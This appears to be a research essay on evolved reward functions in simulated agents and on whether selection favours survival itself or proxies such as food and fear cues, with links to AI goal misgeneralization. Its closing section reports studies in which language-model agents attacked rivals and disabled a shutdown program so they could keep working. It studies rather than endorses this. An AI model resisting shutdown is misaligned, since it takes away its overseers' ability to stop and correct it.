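4. From about generation 100, reinforcement learning contributed less and less, and by the end it had practically stopped.

An evolved agent learned the task in about 10 attempts, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed more than 3,000. Agents that evolved with reinforcement learning alone also improved, but were still behind after 50 attempts. The process resembles the Baldwin effect, except that a way of learning, rather than a behaviour, became innate.

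Populations that had only neuromodulation from the start never learned the task in 1,500 generations. Arnold and colleagues conclude that reward helps evolution find learning that can later work without it. This may be right, but their search method was biased towards this result. Some mutations trained the neuromodulation to reproduce what the parent had learned, giving more weight to lives in which the parent had earned more reward. In a population that had not yet learned anything, these mutations had nothing useful to reproduce.

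No agent can die here, and selection ranks agents by their average reward, so reward still determines which of them reproduce even after they have stopped learning from it. Survival pressure therefore hasn't yet replaced reward in this case either. The feeding experiment is better evidence that survival pressure can work without a reward function, although its agents don't learn at all.

In the final agent of the run that Arnold and colleagues examined, the output that once predicted reward remained but no longer had a function. Selection therefore no longer preserved it, just as selection had stopped preserving the evaluation genes in Ackley and Littman's long-lived population. If such an agent met a task that its neuromodulation did not fit, it could no longer fall back on learning from reward.

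## Do the selected rewards value survival or its proxies?

Old agents in Abrantes and colleagues' world let younger relatives eat them, and the reason was clear because the researchers had written the reward function. Evolved reward functions are harder to interpret. Selection could have made survival itself rewarding only if agents could die, an early death lowered their fitness, and some available reward function gave more reward for being alive.

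| Experiment | Can agents die? | Does an early death lower fitness? | Could the reward function reward being alive? | What selection favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley and Littman, artificial world | Yes | Yes | No, a constant cancels out | Rating plants as good, later approaching them from birth |
| Singh and colleagues, food, water and boxes | No | – | Yes, but with no effect on the best policy | Being fed, avoiding thirst, opening boxes |
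| Singh and colleagues, worms | No | – | No | Eating, and actions not taken recently |
| Elfwing and colleagues, robots | Yes | Yes | No | Getting closer to batteries and mates |
| Kanagawa and Doya, predators | Yes | Yes | No | Eating, moving, and company or distance from predators |
| Bailey, coins | Yes | Yes | Only through a fixed penalty for dying early | Less reward for useless coins |
| Abrantes and colleagues, kinship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing, as the reward function did not evolve |

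In four of these seven experiments, no available reward function could reward an agent simply for being alive. In the food, water and boxes experiments, the search could have raised the reward for every state by the same amount, but the agents could not die, so this would not have changed what they should do. Bailey fixed the penalty for an early death, and Abrantes and colleagues fixed the whole reward function. None of the seven therefore compared rewarding survival with rewarding a proxy, and selection favored proxies partly because no alternative was available.

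### Why value anything except descendants?

To explain why people want food and sex as well as children, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, studied an agent that makes a single decision, such as whether to eat something risky. It succeeds, meaning that it lives long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it eats and q if it does not. It gets a noisy signal about each probability and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and eating is worth an extra y whatever happens afterwards. The agent therefore eats when

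y + (estimated p − estimated q) > 0

Evolution sets y. If the agent interprets its signals correctly, the best y is zero, so the agent should value success alone. Otherwise, the best y is usually the amount that corrects the agent's error in cases where it is nearly undecided.

In one of their examples, an agent that does not eat always has a one in three chance of success, but its signal of that chance is a random number between 0 and 1. If it eats, its chance varies between 0 and 1, and it sees this chance exactly. An agent that values only success will succeed 50% of the time, and one that also knows about the one in three chance will succeed 55.6% of the time. A liking for eating, at the best value of y = 1/3, makes up for part of this missing knowledge and raises the first agent's success rate to 52.5%.

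The size of a reward should therefore depend on the agent's mistakes as well as on how important the rewarded thing is. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that an animal needs no separate liking for courtship if it likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. The results for thirst fit this view. A penalty for thirst helped Singh and colleagues' Q-learners, but the best reward function for Booth and colleagues' Q-learners, which had much longer to learn, did not include one. Selection could leave out a reward for being alive even if survival were important, because the agents might already be doing enough to stay alive for other reasons.

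Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives another reason for valuing intermediate things: individuals have too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate this with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual that tries each option once, then commits to whichever produced more offspring and tosses a coin if they tie, will choose A only two times in three.

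An individual born preferring A always chooses correctly and has 5/3 offspring on average, compared with 14/9 for one that experiments. After 20 generations, the first type would have about four times as many descendants. Food is easier to learn about because an animal eats many meals in its life. Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, also from 2001, showed that individuals can adapt quickly to gambles with unknown odds if their utility reflects how fast each outcome produces expected offspring.

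Inherited preferences can also be combined with what an individual finds out for itself. In Rayo and Robson's *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012), the best utility function in a simple case is

expected offspring − λ/(1 − λ) × (x − s)²

where x is the agent's action, s is the action that ancestral experience suggests, and λ is the share of the total precision that comes from ancestral experience. Suppose ancestral experience suggests staying 10 metres away from a certain animal, the individual's own observations suggest 2 metres, and the ancestral evidence is four times as precise. Then λ is 0.8 and the best distance is 8.4 metres. The individual reaches this compromise without knowing why it dislikes coming closer.

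Rayo and Robson show that valuing offspring alone is almost never optimal in their model. They also note that the same utility can be written without mentioning offspring, because the number of offspring depends on the action and the state of the world. This makes it harder to tell what an evolved agent values, because an agent that values offspring and one that does not could make the same choices.

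Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that utilities correct errors of prediction, but accuse Samuelson and Swinkels of concluding that utility is unrelated to fitness. This is unfair, because Samuelson and Swinkels expect choices with a large evolutionary benefit to have a large utility, other things being equal. Korb and Brumley's objection that the model's agents have no memory is stronger, since an agent that remembers more may need less correction.

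Korb and Brumley also ran simulations in which utilities and predictions could evolve. The correlation between utility and fitness was positive, negative or near zero, depending on the agents' errors, but never larger than about 0.013. Agents with accurate predictions still evolved an average utility of 0.74 for the better action, even though they had no errors to correct. This is probably because an agent takes this action whenever its total is above zero, so any utility above the threshold leads to the same choice. The size of an evolved reward can therefore be a poor measure of how much the rewarded thing matters.

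### Dangers that kill before they teach

Death is an extreme case of Robson's small-sample problem. An animal may see how two or three of its offspring turn out, but it cannot learn from its own death. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why many people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms. Suppose each walk through a snake-infested swamp has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, while eating a poisonous mushroom has a 2 in 1,000 chance of causing death and otherwise causes illness.

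Eating one mushroom is twice as dangerous as crossing the swamp once. But somebody who eats one and survives will know to stop, so the total risk stays at 0.2%. Crossing the swamp safely teaches a person nothing bad about it, so they keep crossing, and their chance of being alive after 1,000 crossings is only about 37%. An inherited fear of snakes is therefore more useful than an inherited fear of mushrooms, because experience gives no warning about the snakes before it is too late.

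Kanagawa and Doya's predator study is the closest thing to a test of this idea. Their prey inherit four reward weights:

r = w_eat × meals + 0.01 × w_act × effort + 0.1 × w_prey × closeness of other prey + 0.1 × w_pred × closeness of predators

Effort and closeness range from 0 to 1, and closeness refers to the nearest animal in view. A prey animal with a w_pred of −20 gets a reward of −2 for every step it sees a predator right in front of it. The weights start near zero and mutate from parent to child, but each newborn learns its behaviour from scratch. Each of the five main runs lasted 10.24 million steps, or almost 500 generations of prey.

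In every run, prey evolved positive weights for eating and moving. The weight for seeing predators often became negative, as one would expect of fear, but in two runs it became positive for most prey. Prey in those runs also evolved a strong liking for one another's company. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had replaced individual flight as a defence.

In another run, both solutions existed side by side. Members of one lineage mostly had positive rewards for seeing predators and formed larger groups, while members of the other kept more to themselves and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The second lineage eventually became more numerous. The same danger could lead to opposite rewards for seeing predators, and neither rewarded survival itself.

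When predators had larger mouths and could catch prey more easily, the prey's fear and liking for company both became stronger. The reward weight for eating became smaller, although prey still had to eat to live. This too fits the view that a reward weight doesn't measure how necessary something is.

Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls. Falling into one took away 10 units of energy, a serious loss for agents that usually had 10 to 20, but no fear of pitfalls evolved. The agents get no negative reward for losing energy, so a fall does not directly teach them anything. This makes the pitfalls unlike the mushrooms, which survivors could learn to avoid. Unlike the predators, the pitfalls also neither moved nor killed outright. Testing stationary but deadly pitfalls, and moving predators that only injure, would show which of these two differences mattered.

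Animals can also learn about deadly dangers from one another. In experiments by Cook and Mineka that Rayo and Robson describe, monkeys had no inborn fear of snakes but soon acquired it after seeing another monkey react fearfully to one. They were much harder to teach to fear flowers this way. Animals may therefore need to inherit only a readiness to learn a fear, if another animal has already shown it. Kanagawa and Doya's prey learn only from their own rewards, so they need to inherit the fear itself.

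### What another step of life is worth

Like the berry forager, an agent can also avoid danger because death would end its other rewards. Suppose it receives a reward of c at every step, from food or anything else, and dies with probability h after each step. Death is worth 0. With a discount factor of g, the value of its life is

V = c + g(1 − h)V, so V = c / (1 − g(1 − h))

With g at 0.99, the value of living in a safe place and in a dangerous one is:

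| Reward per step | Safe place, h = 0.001 | Dangerous place, h = 0.01 | Immediate death |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.05 | 4.55 | 2.51 | 0 |
| c = −0.05 | −4.55 | −2.51 | 0 |

An agent with the positive reward should choose the safe place, while one with the negative reward should choose the dangerous place and would do even better by dying immediately.

Adding a constant to every reward has a larger effect where agents live longer. The value of life changes by the constant times the expected discounted lifetime, which is about 91 steps in the safe place and 50 in the dangerous one. Adding 0.1 to every reward turns the second agent in the table into the first.

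Many of the reward functions from the fixed-lifespan experiments would be dangerous for an agent that could die. In the boxes experiment with no food for the first 10,000 steps, the best reward function gave a hungry agent either −0.01 or −0.05 at every step. If one of the grid's squares had contained a trapdoor that killed the agent, the agent would have tried it before any food appeared, because its estimates for ordinary actions would soon have fallen below zero while its estimate for the untried trapdoor was still about zero. These optimistic starting values also helped the agent find boxes.

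But the values in the table assume that the agent knows the risk of dying, and an agent that learns alone has never experienced death. Every step it remembers led to another step. It will therefore estimate the same value, c / (1 − g), in both the safe place and the dangerous one. Here that value is 5 or −5, depending on the sign of c.

In Kanagawa and Doya's predator study, each animal has its own neural network, and newborns start with random ones. Whatever value the program assigned to the moment after death could therefore change only a network that would never act again. If these animals had inherited a constant reward for being alive, it would have added the same amount to all their value estimates. Selection could have favoured it only through side effects on learning, such as making newborns more or less optimistic. For the same reason, the animals cannot learn that staying alive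 will bring them more meals, so their learning does not lead them to value survival either for itself or as a means.

A reward for being alive can guide both Bailey's Ents and the families of Abrantes and colleagues, because their shared networks learn from deaths. Elfwing's robots, like Kanagawa and Doya's animals, learn their movements from scratch in each life, so they cannot learn from another's death. Proxies would probably have had an advantage for these agents even if the researchers had included a reward for being alive, because a cue such as the sight of a predator can teach an animal while it still has time to turn around.

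### From rewards to goals

An agent may also come to pursue something other than what its reward function rewards. Hubinger and colleagues warned of this risk in trained AI systems in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), using human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people mostly pursue other things and often use contraception.

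Alexander Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that the same can happen with reward. A reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not include any thought of reward. An agent that has learned to walk towards berries might keep doing so even if it could later press a button that gave it more reward. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the general problem in the video game CoinRun. They trained agents on levels where a coin was always at the far right, and when they moved the coin, the agents still ran to the right.

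Metoyer's test of a reset action does not refute Turner. The agents had the action throughout training, so reward could strengthen its use. Testing whether agents seek reward for its own sake would require adding the action after training and giving them information about what it does.

Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution is a poor model of AI training because it shapes brains only indirectly, through mechanisms such as reward circuits and learning rules, whereas AI developers train a network's behaviour directly. The experiments with evolved rewards have the same two levels as animals, evolution and learning. Their outer loop corresponds to choosing a reward function for an AI system, and their inner loop to training the system on it. An agent can therefore depart from fitness both because its reward function rewards a proxy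 and because it learns to pursue something other than its reward.

The second gap should be small for a simple Q-learner that has tried every action in every state many times. It could be larger for Kanagawa and Doya's neural networks, which have to generalize to new situations. Their reward weights show what an animal's experience reinforces, but not how it would behave if food and movement were no longer linked in the way it had learned.

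Philosophers disagree about whether reward should count as a goal. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares reward signals to signals from the eye. A signal from the retina helps an animal estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the signal. Similarly, a reward signal could be evidence about an underlying quantity the animal is trying to obtain. On this view, an animal that learned a reward was fake could disregard it, as we can disregard an optical illusion.

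This may describe people, who can want a doughnut less after reading its calorie count. It fits the learners in these experiments much less well, because their algorithms maximise the reward itself. De Font-Reaulx also accepts that misleading signals can defeat this kind of learning, for instance if the real target is healthy eating but the signal comes from sugar. If the real target were survival, an evolved liking for food would similarly mislead an agent wherever food had stopped being good for it.

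Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, agree with Barto that rewards arise inside the animal. They propose that animals compare their current internal state with a desired one and find it rewarding to reduce the difference. An agent that tried to keep its energy near a desired level would come closer to valuing survival than one that got a reward for every meal. But it would still value a proxy, because it could have plenty of energy and still be in danger from a predator.

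Another possibility is that no single quantity describes what an agent wants. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) calls for a more careful version of the common assumption that every goal amounts to maximising reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) uses evolutionary fitness to discuss whether one number can stand for several objectives. Each lineage ends up with one number of descendants, but none of its members needs to have a single goal. An evolved forager might have one habit for finding food and another for avoiding predators, without any general aim of staying alive.

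### Tests that would tell the answers apart

To find out what evolved agents value, an experimenter would have to separate food, energy and survival, then let the agents learn under the new conditions without further evolution. The agents in the last column below would need a way to learn from deaths, such as a network shared by many individuals.

| Change to the world | Inherited reward for the cue | Inherited reward for gaining energy | Inherited reward for being alive |
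|---|---|---|---|
| Food looks and tastes the same but gives no energy | Keeps eating it | Looks for other food | Looks for other food |
| Predators become harmless, and food grows beside them | Still keeps away | Goes to the food | Goes to the food if it needs it |
| The richest food is in a deadly place | Goes there if the food is rich enough | Goes there if the food is rich enough | Stays away if the reward for life is large enough |

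The reward function of Kanagawa and Doya's animals depends on how many food items they eat, not on how much energy the food provides, so the first prediction is that they should keep eating empty food and starve. If they stopped eating it, that would be evidence that they had learned to pursue something other than what their reward function rewards.

The second test concerns cues that once meant danger. Samuelson and Swinkels mention that people remain afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. An animal with a strongly negative w_pred should likewise keep its distance from a predator that could no longer bite, even if it went hungry as a result. An animal that avoided predators only because they had endangered its future meals should stop avoiding them once it learned that they were safe.

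The third test can use the numbers from the worked example. Suppose the safe place gives 0.05 units of food reward per step and the dangerous place gives 0.10. A learner that knows the risks and is rewarded only for food would value the safe place at 4.55 and the dangerous one at 5.03, so it should choose the dangerous place. If it also received 0.05 for each step it was alive, the values would be 9.10 and 7.54, and it should choose the safe place.

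But choosing danger would not necessarily mean that an agent valued food more than survival. An agent lives for about 1,000 steps in the safe place and 100 in the dangerous one, so it gets five times as much food in total by staying safe. The first learner chooses danger only because it discounts the future. The experimenter would therefore have to repeat the test with several discount factors. An agent that cared only about food should switch to the safe place as its discount factor increased.

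None of the experiments ran this full set of tests, though some came close to parts of it:

- Bailey's Ents with fixed rewards kept collecting useless coins until their populations died out. This resembles both the test with empty food and the choice between reward and life. But the Ents were very short-sighted, and those with changing rewards had many generations in which to adapt.
- The pitfalls in the predator study reversed the test with harmless predators, since they were a real danger without an old cue.
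- Abrantes and colleagues' agents did give up their lives, but for relatives whose survival also counted towards their reward.

A more direct experiment would add a heritable weight to Kanagawa and Doya's reward function that sets a constant reward for each step of life. In some populations, each animal would learn alone. In others, families would share a network that keeps learning after individuals die. If the argument about solitary learners is right, the new weight should drift in their populations, except to the extent that it affects early learning. In the populations with shared networks, it could become positive if the other rewards did not already make the agents careful enough. The experimenters could then remove the food or the visible predators and see whether any caution remained.

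### Survival behaviour without survival selection

Some language-model agents act to preserve themselves although nobody selected them for survival. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put such agents in a grid world where they used energy and died when it ran out. The agents could gather food, share it, reproduce and attack one another. When food was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked in more than 80% of cases. When agents were told to fetch treasure from behind a zone of deadly poison, 33% obeyed, compared with 100% when there was no poison.

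This is close to the third test, with an instruction in place of a reward for food. But language models learn from human writing, in which people and fictional characters usually try to stay alive. The agents may have been imitating that behavior after reading that they could die. They could also read about the danger in advance, while Kanagawa and Doya's animals could only inherit a reaction to it.

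Other language-model agents have interfered with their own shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that a program would shut them down before they finished. Some models disabled the program and carried on. They may have done this to complete the task, much as a forager might avoid death to get more food. A test could offer models a way to complete the task that required being shut down. They should accept it if their only goal is to finish the task, and hesitate or refuse if continuing to run is itself a goal.
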